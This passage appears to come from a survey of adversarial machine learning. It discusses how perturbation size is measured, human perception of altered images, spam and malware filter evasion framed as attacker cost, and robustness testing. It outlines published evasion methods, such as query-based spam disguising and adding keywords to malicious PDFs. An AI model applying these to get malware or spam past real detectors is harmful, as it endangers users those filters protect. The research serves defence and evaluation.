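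Suppose a photograph of the night sky, 224 by 224 pixels, is almost entirely black. Raising every value by 8/255 makes the sky very slightly greyer, and this change has an L2 size of about 12.2. Adding a white square of 7 by 7 pixels is a change of about the same L2 size, 12.1, but anyone would see it. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it doesn't depend on where they fall. If the attacker scatters the 49 white pixels across the sky, all four norms stay the same, but the pixels look like stars instead of a square.

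Sen and colleagues measured this effect with 42 people and three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each press of an arrow key made a change slightly stronger, and participants stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. If people judged by L2 distance, every kind of change would become noticeable at the same distance. For the macaw, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255, the median L2 distance at which participants stopped was about 1,049 for a perturbation from projected gradient descent, but about 4,402 when every value moved towards mid-grey by the same amount.

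A different norm would not solve the problem. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. When each value changes by the same amount, the two perturbations have the same size in L1, L2, L∞ and every other Lp norm. But the median participant noticed the change around the eyes at 37 levels and the scattered change only at 62. The 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the changes and takes the cube root, fit best, but even that varied a good deal from one kind of change to another.

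Measured by a norm, an image can even be closer to an image of a different object than to a noisy copy of itself. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 9 from MNIST with an L2 distance of 3.21. Moving every pixel of the 7 up or down by 0.3, a common L∞ limit for MNIST, gives a perturbation with an L2 size of up to 8.4, though a person would still read the result as a 7.

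### Why a shift of one pixel counts as a large change

The opposite failure is also possible, where a change that people hardly see is very large in the norms. When a photograph moves one pixel to the right, each position takes the value of its left-hand neighbour, and the perturbation is the difference between the two values. Suppose neighbouring values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph differ by 0.05 on average. The shift then has an L1 size of about 7,500 and an L2 size of at least 19. Its L∞ size is the largest difference between neighbours, which is close to 1 along a sharp edge, and in a textured picture nearly every value counts towards L0. In L1, L2 and L∞, the shift is larger than a change of 8/255 to every value, although a viewer without the original could hardly tell that the picture had moved.

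Sharif and colleagues report two cases in which slightly shifting and rotating a 32 by 32 image led a network to label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. The L2 distances between the original and altered images were at least 15.83, out of a maximum of 55.43. That is nearly fifty times the average distance Carlini and Wagner needed to make undefended networks assign a randomly chosen target label to images of the same format.

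### What people saw within a small distance

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether a small distance guarantees that two images look alike. They ran three online studies, one per norm, with 399 people in total. Answers about how similar two images are can be vague, so they asked separate groups to label each image by choosing from ten options. If one group labels the original correctly and another labels the altered copy as something else, the two images can't look alike in the sense that matters.

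In each study, one group saw unaltered images, a second saw adversarial examples made to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well. The third group's images were about as far from the originals as the second group's. For the digits, a team member made the third group's images by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, an attack lowered the structural similarity between the original and altered images while staying within the limit. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

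| Norm and distance | Unaltered images | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. A few pen strokes can turn one digit into another, and a count of altered pixels cannot distinguish those strokes from harmless specks. The other two results depend more on the limits that Sharif and colleagues chose. Their L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 now common for CIFAR-10, and their L2 limit of 6 is far more than an attack on an undefended network needs. They acknowledge that lower limits might not fool people, though the attacks on their two hardened networks might then fail as well. So a norm can serve as a cautious stand-in for what people notice when the limit is very small, but it excludes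 many changes that people would not notice, and it is unreliable at the larger limits needed to attack hardened networks.

### Distances built to match human vision

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, is meant to capture visible differences better than the norms do, but it has the same two weaknesses. It compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and gives a score of up to 1, for identical images. Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 for the horse and its slightly rotated copy. Photographs of two different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 for one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it.

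A later measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), uses a neural network. It passes both images through the network and records the activations, the numbers that each layer computes. After rescaling them so that no layer dominates, it takes the Euclidean distance between the two lists:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

where φ(x) is the full list of rescaled activations for image x. The later layers respond to textures and shapes over larger areas, so a slight shift tends to alter them less than it alters the pixels.

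Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, limited perturbations by LPIPS instead of a norm. In a study with online workers, they found that LPIPS tracked human judgements well across seven types of attack. They then trained a classifier on attacks within an LPIPS limit and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes against five other attacks: L2, L∞, warping, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression. It classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, although it had trained on none of them. Classifiers trained on L2 attacks and L∞ attacks scored 12.3% and 0.5% respectively. The researchers also used LPIPS to build a stronger attack, which cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

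Jordan and colleagues found that attackers gain a similar advantage from combining a small added perturbation with slight shifts, rotations and warping. At the same perceptual distance, the combined attacks caused far more errors than any one of these changes alone. Recent attacks routinely use perceptual measures. *DASH* (2025), for example, limits perturbations by SSIM instead of a norm and obtains similar results with LPIPS.

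But a distance computed with a neural network is itself vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. These perturbations change a network's activations a lot while changing the pixels only a little, so the distance can be large when a person barely sees the change. Sen and colleagues observed this with the last hidden layer of an image classifier. At the point where people first noticed a change to the macaw, the median distance in that layer was 13.6 for a perturbation from projected gradient descent and 1.8 for scattered red dots. An attacker can also search for visible changes that the measure scores as small. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) cites this danger and the frequent disagreement between measures as reasons to report nine of them instead of one.

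The existing measures also did poorly in a large study of human ratings. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that recolour or regenerate parts of an image with no limit on any pixel norm. Earlier work had presented such attacks as imperceptible. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without the originals for comparison. An attack would pass if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. The gaps ranged from 1.1 to 2.7, so all six attacks failed. The alterations may have been more noticeable than usual because the attacks targeted an adversarially trained network, which tends to require larger changes.

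Fazlija and colleagues then compared the ratings with 15 measures that score an altered image against its original. Even the best measure rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the ratings, and for three of the attacks its correlation was close to zero. This doesn't flatly contradict the good result for LPIPS in 2020, because a measure can rank types and strengths of attack in roughly the right order and still fail to predict which images from a single attack will look suspicious. An attacker who wants to get one particular image past a moderator needs to predict whether that image will look suspicious.

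### Perturbations that sway people

A perturbation can affect a person who doesn't notice it, a possibility that the discussion so far leaves out. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues found this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They computed targeted perturbations against ten networks at once, after adding to each network a layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. They then showed the images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

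People made more mistakes when the perturbation aimed at the wrong label than when the same perturbation was turned upside down. The flipped version has the same size in every norm but had almost no effect on networks. In another condition, neither of the labels offered was right. A participant might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". Participants chose the label the perturbation aimed at more often than chance in all three groups of images. However, viewers could see these perturbations on the screen. They changed pixel values by 32 levels out of 255, or by 40 where neither label was right.

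Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, removed both the time limit and the large perturbations in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, for instance a vase of flowers, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They could look for as long as they liked before choosing the more cat-like copy or, in other trials, the more truck-like one. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not simply picking the more distorted copy.

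When no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, the 389 participants in this experiment made the choice the attack was designed to produce 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger perturbations. A neural network that was not used to compute the perturbations made the intended choice 85.3% of the time. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

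Researchers disagree about whether people and networks respond to the same features. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give, even for patterns resembling television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied that much of this agreement came from educated guessing based on colours and a short list of answers, and that it fell to near chance once they controlled for such cues. Their objection applies less to the DeepMind experiments, where both pictures came from the same photograph and the perturbations were hard to see.

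"Imperceptible" can therefore mean several things. Viewers may be unable to tell the altered image from the original when they have both, or may just suspect nothing when they see the altered one alone. They may see the alteration and still recognise the same object, as people with enough time did at 32 levels. They may also notice nothing and still lean slightly towards the attacker's label, as people did at 2 levels. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the definition of an adversarial example does not require the alteration to be invisible, since otherwise no image could be an adversarial example for humans. The small effect on people's choices hardly matters to an attacker who wants to avoid detection, because people still see a vase.

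### More accurate models need larger perturbations

If size tracks visibility, attacks should become easier to spot as models become harder to fool. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on 283 image classifiers in *Adversarial Alignment*. For each classifier and each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that would change the label. The more accurate classifiers generally needed larger perturbations (rank correlation 0.70), and the most accurate one withstood perturbations about as large as adversarially trained networks did.

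Some of that increase may come from image size. The most accurate network takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, where changing every value by the same amount gives an L2 size 1.5 times as large as at 224 by 224. But Linsley and colleagues found nearly the same correlation, 0.72, with L∞, which does not grow with the number of pixels. Their search took only three gradient steps per attempt, so it probably overestimated the minimum perturbation size.

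Linsley and colleagues compared the perturbations with maps in which people had marked the parts of each object that help them recognise it, such as an animal's face. Attacks on more accurate models matched the maps less closely (rank correlation −0.53). Larger perturbations may be easier to see, but on the most accurate models they fall mostly on parts of the picture that people treat as unimportant and may dismiss as noise. Training networks to rely on the features people had marked partly reversed this trend. One such network could be fooled by a perturbation about 60% as large as the one needed to fool an adversarially trained network of the same design, and it was 14 percentage points more accurate on ordinary images. Attacks on the retrained networks had to distort features such as a monkey's face, where a viewer is more likely to notice the change.

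### The need for a viewer

Sen and colleagues observe that the argument depends on someone looking at each suspicious image before the classifier receives it. Some systems have such an inspector, but many others sort uploads or scan documents by the million, and no one opens the files unless something goes wrong. A better perceptual distance would not help in a system without a viewer, because there would be no one's perception to predict. If visibility were the only reason to care about size, an attacker on such a system would have no reason to prefer a change of 2 levels to one of 200. Gilmer and colleagues argue that even where people do look, real attackers seldom need their changes to be invisible.

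## The view that size measures what the change costs the attacker

On this view, the size of a perturbation measures what the attacker loses by sending the altered input instead of the one he wanted to send. A spammer trying to get past a filter, for example, has a reason to change each message as little as possible, because every word he deletes, misspells or pads out makes the message a worse advertisement. He suffers that loss whether or not anyone looks for signs of tampering.

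*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces this line of work to 2004, nine years before the first adversarial examples for deep networks. Spammers were already getting past filters by misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of ordinary mail. To predict how far spammers would go, researchers had to consider what each change cost them and how much a delivered message earned.

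### A price for every word

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assigns a cost to each change a spammer makes to a feature of a message, such as the presence of a word. The cost of an altered message is the sum of the costs of its changes. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost alteration that the filter will accept, and sends the result only if it costs less than he gains by getting through. In the experiments, that gain was 20 per message.

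The group tested three sets of attacker costs on 481 spam messages. The filter used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from individual words.

| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by a filter that anticipates him |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add words, at 1 each | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms, at 1 each | 408 | 164 |

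The second filter works out which original messages the spammer might have altered to produce the one it received. This requires knowing the penalty the spammer assigns to each change, which Dalvi and colleagues admit a real defender could only guess. The synonym test also represented the text differently, so the 408 does not show the effect of the penalties alone.

### The message the spammer most wants to send

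Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their spammer sends test messages to an account behind the filter and sees which ones arrive. He has one ideal message, xᵃ, the email that makes the best sales pitch for his product. Any other message x costs him

a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁ᵃ| + a₂|x₂ − x₂ᵃ| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙᵃ|

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the name of the product would hurt sales more than removing most other words, so it has a higher aᵢ. Lowd and Meek call this a linear cost function and assume that every aᵢ is greater than zero. In the uniform version every aᵢ is 1, and the cost of an email is the number of words added or disguised.

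The minimal adversarial cost of a classifier c is the cost of the cheapest message that it lets through:

MAC(c, a) = the minimum of a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0

where c(x) = 0 means "not spam". The higher this number, the worse the advertisement that the spammer has to settle for. It depends on the price list as well as the filter, so two spammers with different products can face different minimal costs at the same filter.

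If the classifier is linear and the features can take any value, the lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the highest ratio of absolute weight to cost per unit of change. The four-pixel classifier used earlier had weights of 3, −1, 2 and −2 and a gap of 0.8 to close. If every pixel costs the same to change, the attacker changes only the first, as in the L1 solution. If the pixels instead cost 6, 1, 1 and 4 per unit, the third has the highest ratio. Changing it by 0.4 closes the gap at a cost of 0.4, while closing the gap with the first pixel would cost 1.6.

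Words are harder, because an email either contains a word or doesn't. Even finding out whether a word matters to the filter can be intractable. Lowd and Meek's attack therefore only approximates the minimum cost. It starts from a legitimate email that the filter accepts and changes it step by step towards the ideal spam message. Each step removes one difference between the two, or replaces two differences with one new one, provided the filter still accepts the result. When no such step remains, the cost is at most twice the minimum.

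Lowd and Meek tested the attack on two linear filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. The attacker could use 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 words chosen at random. Each word counted as 1 toward the attacker's cost. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

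| Filter and word list | Median cost in words | Highest cost | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 723 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 761 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 759 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 49 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 72 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
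| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 64 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

The attack's cost was never more than one and a half times the minimum, well below the theoretical limit of two. But the table leaves out runs in which the attack couldn't start because no change to the message body altered the filter's decision. These made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. The flat cost of 1 per word is also an assumption, since nobody measured how many sales a spammer loses by adding 23 irrelevant words.

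### The cost of a change and the effort of finding it

The last column of the table shows attack effort, which is separate from perturbation cost. Against the naive Bayes filter, an attacker with the full dictionary typically changed 23 words after 261,000 queries. With the list of common words, he changed 34 after 25,000. The extra queries gave him a better advertisement. If he sends the same message to a million people, he runs the queries once but loses some sales on every copy, so the longer search may well be worth it. An attacker sending only one message might prefer the shorter search.

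Image attacks involve the same trade-off. The Carlini and Wagner attack takes far more computation than the fast gradient sign method and finds much smaller perturbations. The longer search is worthwhile only if the attacker benefits from a smaller perturbation.

Some papers blur this distinction. Biggio and colleagues recommend a distance that reflects either the attacker's effort in manipulating an input or the cost of doing so. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) counts both money and computation as costs, but the norm of δ can't measure computation.

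### Weights of zero and infinity

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the linear cost function to a weighted version of the whole family of Lp norms:

cost(x) = (c₁|x₁ − x₁ᴬ|ᵖ + c₂|x₂ − x₂ᴬ|ᵖ + … + cₙ|xₙ − xₙᴬ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᴬ is the input the attacker most wants to send, and each c is the cost weight of one feature. With p = 1, the formula is Lowd and Meek's function. With p = 2 and every weight equal to 1, it is the L2 distance.

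Nelson and colleagues also allow cost weights of zero and infinity. A cost weight of zero means that the attacker can change the feature freely, and an infinite one means that the feature must stay unchanged. A spammer's link to his shop comes close to having an infinite cost weight, since the message is useless without it. In the four-pixel example, an infinite cost weight on the first pixel forces the attacker to use the other three, which raises the smallest L1 perturbation from 0.267 to 0.4 and the smallest L2 perturbation from 0.189 to 0.267.

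The group also found that an attacker can come close to the minimal cost without first locating the classifier's boundary. An earlier version, *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), explains why for weighted L1 costs. Suppose the inputs the filter blocks form a convex set, so that any input on a straight line between two blocked ones is also blocked. The attacker picks a trial cost and tests each feature separately, raising and lowering it by the full amount that cost allows. If the filter blocks all of these inputs, it also blocks every input with a lower cost, so the attacker has to raise the trial cost. If it lets one through, the attacker can try a lower cost. With 784 features, this takes at most 1,568 queries per trial cost. The decision regions of a deep network are generally not convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the classifiers in most image research.

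### The same problem with pictures

Szegedy and colleagues cited none of the spam research in 2013, but their problem has the same structure.

| | Spam filter, 2005 | Image classifier, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The ideal email, xᵃ | A photograph, x |
| Condition for success | c(x) = 0, "not spam" | f(x + r) = l, the target label |
| Quantity to minimise | Weighted sum of changes | L2 length of r |
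| What the attacker knows | The filter's answers to his queries | The whole network |

Their minimum perturbation is therefore a minimal adversarial cost in which every pixel is weighted equally. But nobody had chosen those weights to fit an attacker. Biggio and Roli recall that their own group wanted to evade spam and malware detectors, while Szegedy's wanted to understand what a network had learned. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would alter the label, expecting visible changes to the object or its background, and were surprised to find hardly any.

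The starting points also differ in what they mean to the attacker. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that Lowd and Meek begin with a malicious input and disguise it, the reverse of the usual practice with images. The distance between a spammer's disguised message and xᵃ measures a loss because xᵃ is the message he wanted to deliver. In the ostrich experiment, the starting point was a randomly chosen photograph that no attacker particularly wanted to send.

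In the malware experiments of Biggio and colleagues, also from 2013, the size of the change does reflect the attacker's constraints. Their detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a PDF file. Removing an object from such a file can corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts, and the size of the change was the number of keywords added. This restriction matters even if no person looks at the file, because the malicious code has to survive. Nearly every malicious file got past a linear detector after 5 to 10 additions. The attack kept adding the keyword with the greatest weight until its count reached the limit, then moved to the next, as Lowd and Meek's rule for linear classifiers would suggest.

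### Reasons to limit the change when no one looks

A targeted attack is trivial without some kind of limit. Lowd and Meek point out that if the cost function gives every input the same cost, the attacker needs no queries, because any legitimate email he already has is as good as any other. Likewise, an attacker who wants the label "ostrich" can submit a real photograph of an ostrich.

This argument shows that the problem needs some restriction, but a small norm is only one of many possibilities. An attacker willing to submit an image of a real ostrich also has no need for an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues note that if a small perturbation fails, the attacker may make a larger one or choose a different starting point. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, argues that researchers often misjudge the economics of such attacks, since obscuring or removing a stop sign is easier than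 computing a perturbation for it.

Size can matter to an attacker who must keep something of the original, such as malware that must still run or an advertisement that must still sell. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside pictures, where text filters couldn't read it. When filters learned to extract text from pictures, the spammers covered it with noise. Customers saw the picture only after the filter had accepted it and weren't checking it for tampering, but too much noise would have made the offer unreadable to them. A norm is a crude measure of that loss, because the same amount of noise does no harm in an empty margin but could lose the spammer a sale if it covers the telephone number.

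The attacker may also control only part of the input. For example, someone who alters a road sign can't alter the sky behind it. Biggio and Roli handle this by setting the lower and upper limits of each background pixel to its original value, which has the same effect as an infinite cost weight. This restricts where the attacker can make changes but not how large they can be, so he can still paint the sign any colour.

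The remaining reason is that size allows comparisons between attacks and between classifiers, whatever the attacker's circumstances. If two attacks start from the same image and reach the same label on the same classifier, the one that finds the smaller perturbation has the more effective search. If the same attack needs larger perturbations on one classifier than on another, the first classifier is probably harder to fool. Both comparisons hold regardless of who looks at the picture, but only for the chosen norm. For example, a second classifier could have the same gap of 0.8 as the four-pixel classifier but weights of 2.5, −2.5, 2.5 and −2.5. It would be harder to fool than the four-pixel classifier in L1, where it needs a perturbation of 0.32 instead of 0.267, but easier in L∞, where it needs 0.08 instead of 0.1.

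That reversal had practical consequences for spam filtering. Biggio and Roli recount that researchers before 2010 tried to protect linear filters by making their weights more even, so that a spammer would have to change more words. This makes sense if each additional word makes the attack harder, but it offers no such protection against an attacker who can easily change every feature slightly.

### When a change costs nothing

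The main objection to the cost view is that changing a pixel may cost the attacker nothing. An attacker who uploads a file can first alter any of its pixel values without making the upload more expensive. If he doesn't care how the picture looks, its distance from the original doesn't measure any loss to him.

The four-pixel classifier shows what follows. Give the fourth pixel a cost weight of zero and leave the others at 1. The classifier's own weight for that pixel is −2, so lowering the pixel by 0.4 raises the score gap by 0.8, which is all the attacker needs. The minimal adversarial cost is zero. Yet this perturbation is larger than the smallest one in every norm from the earlier calculation:

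| Norm | Smallest successful perturbation | Free perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| L2 | 0.189 | 0.4 |
| L1 | 0.267 | 0.4 |

An attacker who minimised any of these norms would make costly changes he didn't need to make. A small cost can remain if the fourth pixel can't fall far enough to close the whole gap. If it starts at 0.3, it can fall only to zero, which closes 0.6 of the gap. The attacker must then raise the first pixel by 0.067 to close the rest, which costs 0.067.

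Lowd and Meek avoid the problem by assuming that every change costs something. If changing pixels costs nothing, the minimal adversarial cost is zero for any classifier that gives the target label to at least one possible image, whether the classifier fails after a change of 1/255 or only when the attacker replaces the whole picture.

Perturbation size can still be reported as a property of the classifier rather than a cost to the attacker. In the example, 0.189 is still the L2 distance from the image to the nearest point where the label changes, even if no attacker has a reason to make that change. This defence is sound, but it gives up the claim that size matters because it costs the attacker something. It also leaves the choice of norm unjustified, since the attacker's losses are no longer a reason to prefer L2 to L∞ or equal weights to unequal ones.

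Another response is to keep the cost view but replace the norm with real prices. Kireev and colleagues say that researchers largely abandoned adversarial costs after the discovery of adversarial images, and they reintroduce these costs for data such as bank transactions. In one of their examples, a fraud detector sees the amount of a payment and the type of device that sent it. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone costs the fraudster money, though it makes little sense to ask whether the change is imperceptible. The defender doesn't need to know the exact cost, because a system that is secure against an attacker with low costs is also secure against one with higher costs.

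Kireev and colleagues can also include the risk of detection by subtracting the expected loss from being caught from the attacker's gain. Visibility is then one of several costs to the attacker, and that cost is zero if nobody checks the inputs. For most image classifiers, however, nobody has a list of what each change costs the attacker, so experimenters use norms instead.

### When the harm depends on the label

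In research on cost-sensitive robustness, "cost" means the harm to people who rely on the classifier, not the cost to the attacker. This harm depends on the label that the attack produces. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, record it in a table with a row for each true label and a column for each wrong one. Mistaking a malicious program for a harmless one gets a high entry, and the reverse mistake gets a low one or zero. They still limit the size of the attacker's change with a norm, L∞.

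Their training method concentrates on the mistakes with entries above zero. They compared it with a method that guards against all mistakes equally. The test they used tries to prove that no perturbation within the limit can produce a harmful label. The table shows how often this proof failed, with a limit of 0.2 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Harmful mistake | Equal protection | Cost-sensitive training |
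|---|---|---|
| MNIST: a 4 read as a 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: any other digit read as a 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10: a frog labelled as a bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: a dog labelled as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% |

In all four cases, the error rate on unaltered images also fell slightly. A failed proof doesn't mean an attack exists, so these figures are upper limits on the share of images at risk. Zhang and Evans also tried graded harms, loosely based on a cheque forger who wants a digit to read as a higher one. The harm was the square of the difference between the digits, so reading a 1 as a 9 counted 64 times as much as reading it as a 2. Their training cut the average harm they couldn't rule out from 2.245 to 0.947.

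Attackers also value some outcomes more than others. Kireev and colleagues give each attack a gain and let the attacker spend more on the more valuable attacks, so a fraudster will spend more to disguise a $2,000 payment than a $200 one. They found that a defence that treats all inputs as equally important can do worse against such an attacker, because it protects too little the inputs the attacker values most.

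Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, apply the idea to larger networks and medical images. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the network gives most often. The frequencies of the labels determine an L2 distance within which no perturbation can change the result:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

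Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the frequency of the winning label and p₂ is the frequency of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a frequency into the matching point on the bell curve. In the cost-sensitive version, p₂ is the frequency of the most common harmful label. This frequency can't exceed the runner-up's, so the radius is never smaller than the standard one.

For example, a network with σ = 0.5 might label the noisy copies of a scan as one type of malignant tumour 80% of the time, as another malignant type 15% of the time and as benign 5% of the time. The standard radius is then 0.47, but it rises to 0.62 if the only mistake that matters is calling the tumour benign.

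## The view that size sets a fixed test for the model

On this view, a limit on perturbation size is a rule of a test. It has to be the same for every model and precise enough that two researchers who run the test can agree on the result, but it doesn't have to match what a viewer would notice or how much effort an attack would take.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness", a 2019 guide to such tests by Carlini and colleagues, argues for this view on the grounds that claims of robustness should be falsifiable. Nobody can refute the claim that a classifier "resists adversarial examples", because whoever makes it can dismiss any successful attack as too large to count. But if the claim is that the classifier labels 70% of test images correctly whenever no pixel value changes by more than 8/255, an attack that cuts this to 60% within the limit refutes it. The attacker must also use the limit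 stated in the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand perturbations with an L2 size of up to 1.5, an attack that stays below 0.1 in L∞ but exceeds 1.5 in L2 may reveal something useful, but it doesn't refute the claim.

The test also looks for rare failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attack searches for the fault directly. If a thorough search within the limit finds nothing, random variation within the same limit is unlikely to cause an error.

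Carlini and colleagues also use the test to compare machines with people. Classifiers match people's accuracy on many image collections, yet an attacker can often reduce the classifiers' accuracy to chance with changes that would hardly affect a person. Robustness therefore measures progress that ordinary accuracy misses. A good robustness score still doesn't show that a model sees as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches that conclusion about categorization in a study of ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand L∞ perturbations of 4/255.

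The test assumes that a small enough perturbation doesn't change an image's true label, but this assumption fails once the allowed size is large enough. An L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so any claim of a median minimum perturbation above 9 must be false.

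### Two measures that can disagree

Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions of robustness:

worst-case loss = average over images of [ largest loss(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ within ε ]

mean minimum distance = average over images of [ smallest ‖δ‖ with f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

Some researchers report the median distance instead of the mean. For a targeted test, the condition in the second line becomes f(x + δ) = t. If the loss is the simplest one, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the worst-case loss is the share of images on which an ideal attack succeeds. Robust accuracy is the remaining share.

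Suppose two models classify the same five images correctly, and the smallest successful perturbations have these L2 sizes:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

At a budget of 0.5, no attack on Model A can succeed, but attacks on Model B succeed for the first two images. At a budget of 1.2, attacks on Model A succeed for every image, but attacks on Model B fail for two.

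| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss at ε = 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | A |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 100% | 60% | A |
| Worst-case loss at ε = 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 | B |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1.2 | 0% | 40% | B |
| Median minimum distance | 0.8 | 0.7 | A |
| Mean minimum distance | 0.8 | 1.2 | B |

The rankings of real models change in the same way. Scionis and colleagues found that varying the L2 budget moved 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models by at least five places. Varying the L∞ budget moved all ten of their ImageNet models by at least two places.

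They propose a score that doesn't require choosing a budget. The score is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget, divided by the same area for an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the best real model for that image. In the example, Model A scores 0.58 and Model B scores 0.87. But the area under such a curve equals the mean minimum distance, so the score always ranks models as the mean does. A few very secure images can therefore decide the result, as in the example, where the two models would tie without the fifth image.

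### Training a model for the test

Mądry and colleagues built the test into training. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average worst-case loss:

minimise over θ: average over images of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The budget ε limits the inner search, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. In the four-pixel example, where the gap between "cat" and "dog" is 0.8, the worst L∞ perturbation of size ε lowers the gap by 8ε. If these are the only two labels and ε is 0.05, the gap falls to 0.4 and the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.37 to 0.51. Training on the perturbed input can lower this higher loss by widening the original gap or by shrinking the weights that the attacker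 exploits, whereas ordinary training lowers its loss only by widening the gap.

For a deep network, projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 starts from a random perturbation within 8/255 and takes ten steps of 2/255. Training then updates the network's weights on the perturbed images, and the attack restarts on the next batch. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. This training does not guarantee robustness, since the network is trained only on the perturbations that this attack found. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it.

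Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found an average drop in accuracy of 8.5 percentage points.

### How 8/255 became the usual budget

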